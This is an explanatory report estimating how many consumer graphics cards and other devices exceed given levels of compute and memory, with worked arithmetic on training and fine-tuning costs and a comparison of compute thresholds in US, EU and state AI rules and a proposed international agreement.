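# How many consumer devices exceed given levels of computing power and memory

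## What would a census of computing devices count?

Training an AI model takes a great deal of computation, done on physical machines that a government can count, license or inspect. Partly for this reason, laws and proposed treaties on AI often apply only above a stated amount of computing power. A high threshold covers data centres run by a few companies, while a low enough one also covers equipment that people keep at home, such as gaming PCs, workstations and perhaps consoles and phones. A regulator choosing a threshold therefore needs to know how many devices exceed it.

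Nobody seems to have published a count of consumer devices above given levels of computing power and memory. The research organisation Epoch AI counts AI chips, covering the flagship data-centre products of six designers. It estimates their total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Epoch AI does not track gaming cards, and notes that data-centre products bring in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue. That is a fair reason to leave gaming cards out of a total for the world's computing power, but a much weaker one for a regulator, because a small share of the power can be spread across a very large number of devices.

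The census would count devices. A device here means one graphics card, one console, one phone, or one computer whose processors share their memory. Counts of owners (the people or organisations that hold devices) and sites (the addresses where they keep them) also matter, because inspectors visit addresses, but these have to start from the number of devices.

### Speed and memory

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is how many of these a device performs each second, and 1 TFLOP/s is a trillion per second. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025), a textbook on training large models, notes that many writers use one abbreviation for both. The difference matters for rules because a limit on FLOP restricts a training run, while a limit on FLOP/s restricts a machine.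 Google's 2022 language model PaLM took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a total known as its training compute (AI Impacts, *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?*, 2023). A fast gaming card running at a constant 200 TFLOP/s would need about 400 years to do the same arithmetic.

A device's memory determines whether a job fits on it at all, while its speed determines how long the job takes. A model consists of numbers called weights. A weight stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so the weights alone take up 14 GB in a model with 7 billion of them. According to NVIDIA's technical description of its Blackwell gaming cards, the image generator FLUX.dev needs over 23 GB at 16 bits. That rules out most gaming cards, however fast they are. Storing the weights in 4 bits, a step known as quantisation, reduces the memory needed to less than 10 GB.

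A third limit is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its own memory. Austin and colleagues warn that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily drop to a tenth of that speed if it spends its time moving weights. NVIDIA's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, can read 1,792 GB per second. It has to perform roughly 117 operations for every byte it reads to keep its matrix circuits busy at 16 bits. Real training runs therefore achieve only a fraction of peak speed, which engineers call utilisation. The census still uses peak speed because specification sheets list it, while utilisation depends on the software and the job.

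The computing power and memory a device needs also depend on the task. Training sets all of a model's weights from scratch. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually with a small fraction of the original computation. One popular method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Running a model changes no weights and needs the least computing power and memory. A card that runs a model comfortably may have far too little of either to train it, so a device above a given threshold can't necessarily build anything dangerous.

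Accelerator memory is the memory that a device's graphics or AI processor can use directly. On a graphics card, it is called VRAM. Some computers, including Apple's, instead have unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share. This pool can be far larger than a gaming card's VRAM. An NPU, or neural processing unit, is a low-power circuit in phones and laptops designed mainly to run trained models.

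### Why the advertised speed misleads

The choice of measure can matter as much as the threshold. The US government once rated computers for export control by a formula called composite theoretical performance. It replaced the formula in 2006 because, according to the Federal Register notice *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, the formula rated off-the-shelf machines with cheap microprocessors on a par with specialised high-end systems. A count of AI-capable devices based on their advertised speeds today will have much the same problem.

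The RTX 5090 went on sale in early 2025 and still belongs to NVIDIA's current generation. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape*, from 1 December 2026, relays rumours that the next generation will arrive in 2028. NVIDIA advertises "3352 AI TOPS", or 3,352 trillion operations per second, on the card's product page, but does not say what kind of operation. The company's technical description has the full breakdown.

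| What the figure counts | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers, with sparsity (the advertised figure) | 3,352 |
| 4-bit numbers, dense | 1,676 |
| 8-bit numbers, dense | 419 |
| 16-bit numbers, dense | 209.5 |
| Graphics cores, 16-bit or 32-bit numbers | 104.8 |

Baseten's *GPU Architecture* explains that a chip can skip multiplications by zero if two of every four values in a matrix are zero. Manufacturers then quote a speed twice the dense figure, which assumes that the chip skips nothing. Ordinary training does not produce such matrices. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* also uses the dense figure.

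The next two rows concern precision. Shorter numbers are quicker to multiply, but four bits can represent only sixteen different values. The census measures speed by dense 16-bit throughput because 16 bits is a common format for training and specifications for most kinds of device give a 16-bit speed or enough information to work one out. This measure understates what some devices can do, since developers also do part of their training in 8 bits. By this measure, the RTX 5090 has a sixteenth of its advertised speed, or about a fifth of the speed of an H100.

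The last row describes a different part of the chip. Graphics cores do general arithmetic for drawing images, while tensor cores do only matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in AI models. Descriptions of gaming hardware often give the graphics figure in TFLOPS. For this card it is half the matrix figure, so a count that confuses the two could be too high or too low.

The speeds in the 16-bit row also depend on how precisely the chip adds. To multiply matrices, a chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products, and it can keep the running total in 16 bits or, more accurately, in 32. NVIDIA's gaming cards work twice as fast with a 16-bit total, but the census uses the lower speed because training normally calls for a 32-bit total. With a 16-bit total, the RTX 4090 goes from 165.2 to 330.3 TFLOP/s and the RTX 5080 from 112.6 to 225.1, so both cards and their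 owners would be counted above a threshold of 200 TFLOP/s.

NVIDIA calculates these peaks at an official boost clock, but a card can run faster. The RTX 5090's official boost clock is 2.41 GHz, whereas Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* lists an observed maximum of 2.91 GHz. The RTX 4080, at 97.5 TFLOP/s, falls short of a 100 TFLOP/s threshold by proportionally less than that difference. The census uses official figures, but a count that depends on a card so close to the threshold deserves some caution.

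US export rules adjust a chip's speed for numerical precision. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines a chip's "total processing performance" as its peak operations per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers involved. The RTX 5090's dense 4-bit speed gives 1,676 × 4 = 6,704, above the rule's main threshold of 4,800. The 16-bit speed used in the census gives only 209.5 × 16 = 3,352, so a card's 16-bit speed alone is not enough to determine its status under the export rule.

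### From shipments to devices in use

With a measure fixed, the estimate itself is simple. Devices fall into classes, such as gaming cards or consoles, and for each class one needs the number in use and the share of them above the line:

**devices above the line = sum over all classes of (units in use × share above the line)**

The number of devices in use, or the installed base, is smaller than the number ever sold, because devices fail and people throw them away. Where nobody reports the installed base directly, one can estimate it by multiplying the units shipped in each past year by the share still in use, then adding the results.

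AI Impacts used this approach in 2023, though for money and computing power instead of devices. It multiplied each year's spending on graphics processors by the speed a dollar bought and by the share still working, then added up the years. Its best guess was that processors last six years on average, with a standard deviation of one and a half years. Its low estimate used three years, a figure that comes from data-centre chips, and its high estimate assumed that every processor since 2010 still exists. AI Impacts calls these lifespan figures "highly speculative". With Google's own AI chips included, the total came to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10^21. This total doesn't determine the number of devices, since it could come from 40 million devices at 100 TFLOP/s or 400 million at 10 TFLOP/s.

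To see how much the survival rate matters, suppose a company has released four generations of graphics card, two years apart, and sold each within a single year. The last two columns apply AI Impacts' six-year and three-year lifespans, with the same spread for both.

| Age of the cards | Sold (millions) | In use, six-year life | In use, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
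| 5 years | 4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 years | 6 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 8 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| All | 22 | 17.9 | 10.7 |

The shorter lifespan removes 40% of the installed base. Now suppose that a fifth of three-year-old cards and half of one-year-old cards reach the line, and no others do. The count above the line is then 5.2 million with the long lifespan and 4.2 million with the short one, a fall of only 18%. The fall is smaller because powerful devices tend to be recent, and recent devices mostly still work whichever lifespan is assumed. Counts at the higher lines should therefore depend less on the survival rate than counts at the lower ones, and more on accurate sales figures for a few expensive products.

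The share in the second half of the formula has to describe surviving devices rather than all devices sold. In the example, the cards above the line make up 24% of all cards sold but 29% of those in use under the six-year assumption, because the cards no longer in use were mostly weak ones. Surveys of machines in use, such as the one that the games shop Steam runs, are therefore very helpful alongside shipment data. "In use" is also somewhat ambiguous, because a card in a drawer appears in no survey but may still work, and a regulator might care about it.

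Published figures in the census carry the name of whoever published them. The rest are estimates, each with its inputs and a range.

### The lines, and how a rule combines them

The census counts devices at five levels of accelerator memory and five of dense 16-bit throughput. A device that exactly meets a level counts as above it.

| Memory step | A card with this much | Throughput step | The nearest card above it in NVIDIA's tables |
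|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | RTX 3070 | 10 TFLOP/s | RTX 3070 (40.6) |
| 16 GB | RTX 5080 | 50 TFLOP/s | RTX 4070 (58.3) |
| 24 GB | RTX 4090 | 100 TFLOP/s | RTX 5080 (112.6) |
| 32 GB | RTX 5090 | 200 TFLOP/s | RTX 5090 (209.5) |
| 96 GB | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1,000 TFLOP/s | none |

The 96 GB card is a workstation product. The highest throughput level is roughly the speed of one H100, well beyond any gaming card in NVIDIA's tables. The lowest level, 10 TFLOP/s, is low enough that a census would have to consider whether to count consoles and phones.

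A rule that sets limits on both speed and memory can cover only devices that exceed both limits, or any device that exceeds either one. The two versions cover different devices because faster devices don't always have more memory. NVIDIA's tables compare twelve gaming cards from three generations. With limits of 24 GB and 100 TFLOP/s, a "both" rule covers two of them, the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. An "either" rule adds the older RTX 3090, which has enough memory but reaches only 71.2 TFLOP/s, and the RTX 5080, which is fast enough but has only 16 GB. That doubles the number of products, but the number of devices could change by more or less than that, depending on how many of each people own. Unified-memory computers increase the difference between the two counts because many have plenty of memory but modest speed.

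The two counts are linked:

**devices above either limit = devices above the speed limit + devices above the memory limit − devices above both**

Separate totals for speed and for memory are therefore not enough. Someone also has to know the overlap, which means working product by product.

Both forms occur in existing law, sometimes within one sentence. The 2025 export rule covers a chip whose total processing performance is at least 4,800, or one that combines at least 1,600 with a high enough performance density. It can also be unclear from the wording which form applies. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for certain exports to China of chips with processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A chip must be below both limits to qualify,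 so reaching either one is enough to keep it under a presumption of denial. The policy therefore works as an "either" rule for the chips that stay under that presumption, although it is worded as a "both" rule.

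## How much computing power and memory do training and fine-tuning need?

A threshold of 24 GB or 100 TFLOP/s is only meaningful if we know roughly what a device at that level can do. The time and memory a training job needs are both easy to estimate, but the memory estimate has become less reliable as a limit because researchers keep finding ways to train large models on GPUs with little memory.

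### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of its training compute is

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. The estimate appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which puts the cost at about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token.

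Two of the six operations come from the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token. The chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. The other four come from the backward pass, which traces the error in the prediction back through the model. For each layer, the chip calculates how the error depends on the weights, so that it can adjust them, and on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same reasoning but counts only active parameters, those used to process a given token. This matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

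LoRA needs about 4 FLOP per parameter because it leaves the original weights unchanged and so doesn't have to calculate how the error depends on them. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts LoRA's computation at slightly more than two thirds of that for full fine-tuning, with the excess over two thirds coming from the added weights. Less computation doesn't always make training faster. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that a training step took almost the same time with either method on a server with eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips.

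The rule leaves out attention, the part of a model that compares each token with the ones before it. *CWM* (2025) derives the extra computation per token as 6 × sequence length × model width × number of layers. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 layers and a width of 3,584 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, so attention adds about 5% to the rule's estimate for that model with sequences of 4,096 tokens and 43% with sequences of 32,768. The rule is therefore fine for short texts, but its estimate is noticeably too low for long documents.

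### How long a job takes

A device's useful speed is its throughput times its utilisation. Dividing the work by the useful speed of all the devices together gives the time:

**running time = training compute ÷ (devices × throughput × utilisation)**

Fine-tuning all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP. This is a realistic amount of data, since the four customer datasets that O'Neill and colleagues used held roughly 30 to 110 million tokens each. An RTX 4090, with a peak of 165 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 40%, performs 66 trillion useful operations per second and would finish in about 20 hours. LoRA would take about 13 hours if running time fell by the same proportion as computation.

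Training such a model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1, takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 150,000 times as much as the fine-tuning job. A device can therefore be adequate for fine-tuning a model even if it is useless for training one.

The 40% is a cautious assumption for well-written software. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes a training program built for gaming cards and reports its speed on several devices, including the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer with 128 GB of unified memory. The table gives the published speeds and utilisation for full training, with the last column calculated from the speeds.

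| Device | Model size | Number format | Tokens per second | Utilisation | Hours for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 7 billion | 16-bit | 900 | 79% | 31 |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 7 billion | mostly 8-bit | 1,400 | 70% | 20 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 7 billion | 16-bit | 2,700 | 71% | 10 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 7 billion | mostly 8-bit | 4,300 | 61% | 6.5 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 14 billion | mostly 8-bit | 2,000 | 55% | 14 |
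| DGX Spark, 128 GB | 7 billion | 16-bit | 1,700 | 63% | 16 |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | 7 billion | mostly 8-bit | 2,400 | 47% | 12 |

The runs in the 8-bit rows finish sooner but have lower utilisation, because Schultheis and Alistarh measure their utilisation against the higher peak speed that 8-bit arithmetic allows. A mid-range 16 GB card can therefore do nearly the same job as the worked example in the same 20 hours.

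Other software has achieved lower utilisation. O'Neill and colleagues reached only single-digit to low-teen percentages, partly because they split even very small models across all eight chips. Yuan and colleagues reached 35 TFLOP/s with a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090. They list the card's peak as 142 TFLOP/s, which is NVIDIA's figure with sparsity or a 16-bit running total. Utilisation is 25% of that peak, but 49% of the 71.2 TFLOP/s used in the census. A plausible range for a single gaming card is perhaps 25% to 80% of the relevant peak, so the 20-hour estimate could be from 10 to 32 hours.

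By the same arithmetic, one card can train some models from scratch. *Asuka-FM* (2026) reports training an image generator in 149 hours on a single RTX 4090. In a speed test, the card reached 84 TFLOP/s, or 51% of its peak, and used 15.25 GB of memory. At that speed, 149 hours comes to at most about 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The rule for language models can badly underestimate the time for image generators, because much of the work may happen outside the model being trained. In one test with small batches, a fixed component that compresses the images took up 62% of each step.

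### Card-years for large training runs

A card-year is the work one card does running continuously for a year. At its 16-bit peak of 209.5 TFLOP/s, an RTX 5090 performs 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, or 2.6 × 10^21 at 40% utilisation.

A real run suggests that 40% is too low for this card. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 24 RTX 5090s at first and later 96. This took 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP by the rule. The run used 22,514 card-hours, or 2.6 card-years, which implies an average of about 207 TFLOP/s per card. They measured median speeds of 238 TFLOP/s in the first phase and 192 in the second. These average 204 when weighted by card-hours, close to the 207 implied by the rule.

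An average of 207 TFLOP/s is almost exactly the card's 16-bit peak, which no 16-bit run would sustain. Luo and colleagues reached it by doing 72% of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where the card is twice as fast. Allowing for the mix of formats, they put utilisation in the first phase at about 73%. In their tests across five model sizes, using 8-bit arithmetic raised the validation loss, a measure of prediction error on text the model has not seen, by less than 0.004.

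The table uses both speeds.

| Training compute | Card-years at 40% of the 16-bit peak | Card-years at the speed of Luo and colleagues | Cards needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 38 | 15 | 60 to 150 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 380 | 150 | 620 to 1,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,800 | 1,500 | 6,200 to 15,000 |

10^23 FLOP is enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion tokens, and 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 trillion. The lower figures are more relevant to a regulator who wants to know how few cards could reach a given total, because developers already train in 8 bits.

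But the lower figures are probably optimistic for the bottom two rows. Large runs usually train large models, which have to be split across many cards, and gaming cards exchange data slowly. NVIDIA disables direct transfers between them, so Luo and colleagues modified the driver, which raised the one-way speed between cards in a server from 31.5 to 56 GB per second. Training speed per card still fell by about a fifth when they increased the number of cards from 24 to 96, even though the servers were connected by a fast dedicated network. Cards in separate homes, pooled over the internet, would have much slower links.

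### How many bytes a parameter takes

Besides the weights, training needs a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Most developers turn gradients into updates with an optimiser called Adam, which keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Because tiny updates would disappear in 16-bit rounding, the usual method also keeps a copy of the weights in 32 bits. *SlideDP* (2026) lists these components.

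| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weights used in the calculation, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

*ZeRO* (2019) reported the same total seven years earlier. Its example is GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion weights take up only 3 GB but which could not be trained on a 32 GB card with the standard software of the time. Other published totals differ mostly because of choices about what to keep in memory. *BAdam* (2024) counts 18 bytes because it holds gradients in 32 bits, while Yuan and colleagues count 12 because they omit the second copy of the weights.

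Several methods reduce the total. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compresses Adam's averages to 8 bits and stores the second copy of the weights more compactly, which brings the total down to 7 bytes per parameter, or 5 if the program discards each gradient right after using it.

LoRA saves much more memory, since the original weights need neither gradients nor averages. Each original weight takes 2 bytes when stored in 16 bits, or half a byte in 4 bits. The added weights still need the full amount of memory, but there are usually few of them. The next table gives the resulting totals and, in brackets, the lowest memory step in the census that leaves some room for everything else.

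| Method | 8 billion parameters | 30 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, 16 bytes | 128 GB (none) | 480 GB (none) | 1,120 GB (none) |
| Full training, 7 bytes | 56 GB (96 GB) | 210 GB (none) | 490 GB (none) |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 16 GB (24 GB) | 60 GB (96 GB) | 140 GB (none) |
| LoRA on 4-bit weights | 4 GB (8 GB) | 15 GB (24 GB) | 35 GB (96 GB) |

A 48 GB workstation card would be enough for the last entry, but the census has no level between 32 and 96 GB. In practice, 8 GB is barely enough for the entry that lists it, because software often leaves some parts of a model in 16 bits.

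"Everything else" is mostly activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. They grow with the length of the text and the number of texts processed at once. A program can save memory by storing only the input to each layer and recalculating the rest during the backward pass, which adds roughly one extra forward pass of computation. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B needs about 0.8 GB to store the inputs for 4,096 tokens, plus working space for one layer at a time.

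A large adapter, the set of weights that LoRA adds, can also mean a job needs a card with more memory. The adapter's size depends on a setting called the rank. According to Thinking Machines, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256. At 16 bytes per parameter, the larger adapter needs about 11 GB on top of the 16 GB for the model, which is too much for a 24 GB card.

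A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its parameters, but its running time depends only on the active ones. O'Neill and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active. By the 4-FLOP rule, LoRA on 100 million tokens would take an RTX 4090 only five or six hours. The memory requirement is harder to meet. The weights need about 15 GB in 4 bits, but the adapter they used covered every part of the model and had 2.6 billion parameters, which need another 42 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. A smaller adapter would need less. Models like this suit computers with a lot of memory and modest speed.

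### Training large models on small cards

*QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) showed that LoRA works when the model's weights are stored in 4 bits. This made it possible to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB card, which would otherwise have required more than 780 GB. The chip converts the weights back to 16 bits for each calculation, so the method saves memory but not arithmetic. The best chatbot in the paper took 24 hours to train on one card and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a small set of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. That test was generous, and ChatGPT has improved greatly since, but the memory result still holds.

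*GaLore* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead reduced the memory needed for Adam's averages. It compresses each gradient into a smaller matrix, keeps averages only for that matrix, and expands the resulting update before applying it. Unlike in LoRA, all the weights can still change. An 8-bit version made it possible to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch within the 24 GB of an RTX 4090, although the method doesn't shorten the years of computation that a full training run takes.

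*BAdam* divides the model into blocks and updates one block at a time, so only the current block needs gradients and averages. It uses 2 bytes for each parameter in the model, plus 16 bytes for each parameter in the current block. An 8-billion-parameter model split into 32 equal blocks needs about 20 GB before activations, while ordinary full training needs 128 GB.

The newest programs keep most of the data in the computer's main memory and bring it to the card one layer at a time. On the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, Schultheis and Alistarh's basic program could train a 0.5-billion-parameter model but ran out of memory at 1.5 billion. They then recalculated activations, stored Adam's averages in 16 bits, and moved first the averages and later the weights and gradients into main memory. The card then held only about two layers at once and could train a 7-billion-parameter model. This required about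 54 GB of main memory, which fits in a well-equipped gaming PC.

Yuan and colleagues took the same idea further. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB RTX 3090, using 21 GB on the card and 104 GB of main memory. ZeRO-3 Offload, an established program for the same purpose, ran out of memory at that size. Their program processed 341 tokens per second, so 100 million tokens would take about three and a half days. It also trained a 120-billion-parameter model on a 141 GB H200 with 1.5 TB of main memory.

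Moving data back and forth adds little time because the card can fetch the next layer while it works on the current one. Each batch must contain enough text to keep the card busy during the transfer. When Yuan and colleagues turned off this overlap on a larger Nvidia chip, speed fell by about 31%.

These results are a problem for a rule based on accelerator memory. The table of memory steps above suggests that no gaming card can fully train an 8-billion-parameter model, but a 16 GB card with enough main memory has already done nearly that. Main memory is cheap, and owners can add more after buying the computer. A limit on accelerator memory would still slow people down, but it can't reliably stop them from fine-tuning a model of a given size.

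There is less evidence from the cheapest cards. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025) measured LoRA on a single RTX 4060 and found no earlier systematic benchmarks of fine-tuning speed and energy use on single consumer cards. The entries for 8 GB cards are therefore based more on arithmetic than on experiments.

### What LoRA gives up

Thinking Machines found that LoRA, despite using less memory, learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and reasoning examples. The comparison used Llama and Qwen models and ranks from 1 to 512, with the learning rate (the size of each update) tuned separately for each. Adapters that were too small for their dataset kept up at first and then fell behind. LoRA also did worse when it covered only the attention layers, which many earlier projects had assumed was the right choice.

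O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning 72 times, using the same model, data and batch size for both methods in each comparison. Full fine-tuning always reached an equal or lower validation loss, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. When they scored the models' outputs on the actual tasks, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning. The data included only examples that had passed the same evaluation, so messier data might give a different result.

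Older evidence is less favourable to LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Biderman and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, in which LoRA adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning. Adapters of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining, where the model reads large amounts of new text. The paper also describes a 2022 comparison that repeated each experiment 10 to 20 times. LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

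A small desktop computer can fully fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter speech recogniser in about three days. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) adapted one on a DGX Spark. Full fine-tuning took about 73 hours and got 25.6% of words wrong, while LoRA took about 56 hours and got 26.3% wrong. The full run had twice as much audio and went through it twice, so the differences can't be put down to the method alone.

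Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can differ even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, which might matter a great deal to a developer if, for instance, it affects how the model behaves on unfamiliar tasks. For choosing a memory threshold, though, LoRA is close enough to full fine-tuning, because it keeps most of the benefit with an eighth of the memory or less. LoRA's memory needs are therefore the more sensible ones to compare with a threshold.

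### What fine-tuning on one device cannot do

Fine-tuning works best at bringing out or redirecting abilities that a model mostly has already. Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned two models on school mathematics problems. Llama 2 7B, whose original training included no special mathematics data, got 13.5% correct before fine-tuning with five worked examples in the prompt, and about 36% afterwards with none. Qwen2.5-14B, which had seen a lot of mathematics, scored 84.1% with five examples before fine-tuning, which only taught it to do nearly as well without them.

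Fine-tuning a model on one task also tends to make it worse at others. O'Neill and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model on the three tasks it had not been trained on, and each model's average score fell. General instruction-following got worse too. A Qwen3 model scored 0.73 on a standard test of instruction-following after two passes through one dataset, but 0.34 after eight.

Capacity and training time both limit how much new knowledge a model can be taught. Thinking Machines cites earlier work showing that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit per token. At those rates, the 700-million-parameter adapter could memorise about 1.4 billion tokens. This is only a rough guide, because useful learning takes less capacity than memorising. Full fine-tuning avoids the adapter's capacity limit, but training an 8-billion-parameter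 model on 100 billion tokens would still take an RTX 4090 more than two years at 40% utilisation.

Memory for the adapter is not the bottleneck in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from a score. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning here even at rank 1, and attributes this to how little information a score carries, roughly one bit per attempt. One of its experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits in total, far less than a rank-1 adapter can hold.

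Generating the attempts takes longer than training on them. To generate one token, a card has to read all of the model's weights, which take up 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model in 16 bits. An RTX 5090 can read them about 112 times per second, so if it works on sixteen attempts at once, it generates at most about 1,800 tokens per second. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, the mathematics experiment would need about two days of generation and a day and a half of LoRA training, which a hobbyist could easily manage.

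DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, learned from 5.3 million attempts. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce its results. But if every attempt ran to 8,192 tokens, the limit in one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a single RTX 5090 would need about nine months to generate them and another six to train on them, even with an 8-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters and would take up about 335 GB at 4 bits per parameter, more than three times the highest memory step in the census.

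## Does the limit apply to a chip, a cluster or a training run?

Whether a rule covers any consumer devices depends on what it measures. US export rules rate individual chips, and a single RTX 5090 scores above their main threshold. California's AI law applies to training runs, and the same card would have to run for at least 15,000 years to reach the law's threshold. A limit on clusters, or groups of chips that can work together, falls in between. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a cluster limit that 41 RTX 5090s in one building would exceed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

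| Unit | Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force |
| Training run | New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Training run | EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| Training run | European Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Published in July 2025 |
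| Training run | The institute's draft agreement | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring), 10^24 FLOP (ban) | Proposal |
| Cluster | US executive order of 2023 | 10^20 operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Cluster | The institute's draft agreement | 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal |
| Chip | US export rule | Total processing performance of 4,800 | In force |

### Limits on training runs

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York copied this definition in a bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March, according to Cooley's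 *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the signed version kept the 10^26 threshold.

Most duties in both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California, a smaller developer that reaches 10^26 operations must still publish a high-level transparency report, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

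Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model on a gaming card doesn't seem to become a frontier developer under SB 53, because the law reserves that term for a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have separately covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

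The European thresholds are lower. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 8B, a third is about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 50,000 times as much as the 20-hour fine-tuning job on an RTX 4090 described earlier. Even for a model trained with just over 10^23 FLOP, a third would take an RTX 5090 at least five years.

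None of these rules is based on the number of devices. A person who renders films on a thousand of their own graphics cards has no duties under these rules, while a company that rents chips for a few weeks may have many. Graphics cards in homes are relevant to a training-run threshold only if their owners can pool them.

### Limits on clusters

President Biden's 2023 executive order required owners to report any cluster that was in a single data centre, had internal network links faster than 100 Gbit/s and could perform 10^20 operations per second. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 100,000 H100s or 480,000 RTX 5090s, so the rule would never have affected a consumer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

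The institute's limit is about 6,000 times lower. It covers any group of AI chips with more combined speed or memory than 16 H100s (15,824 TFLOP/s or 1,280 GB). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they work together on a job over a network. Countries that signed the agreement would have to bring every such cluster into a facility open to inspectors.

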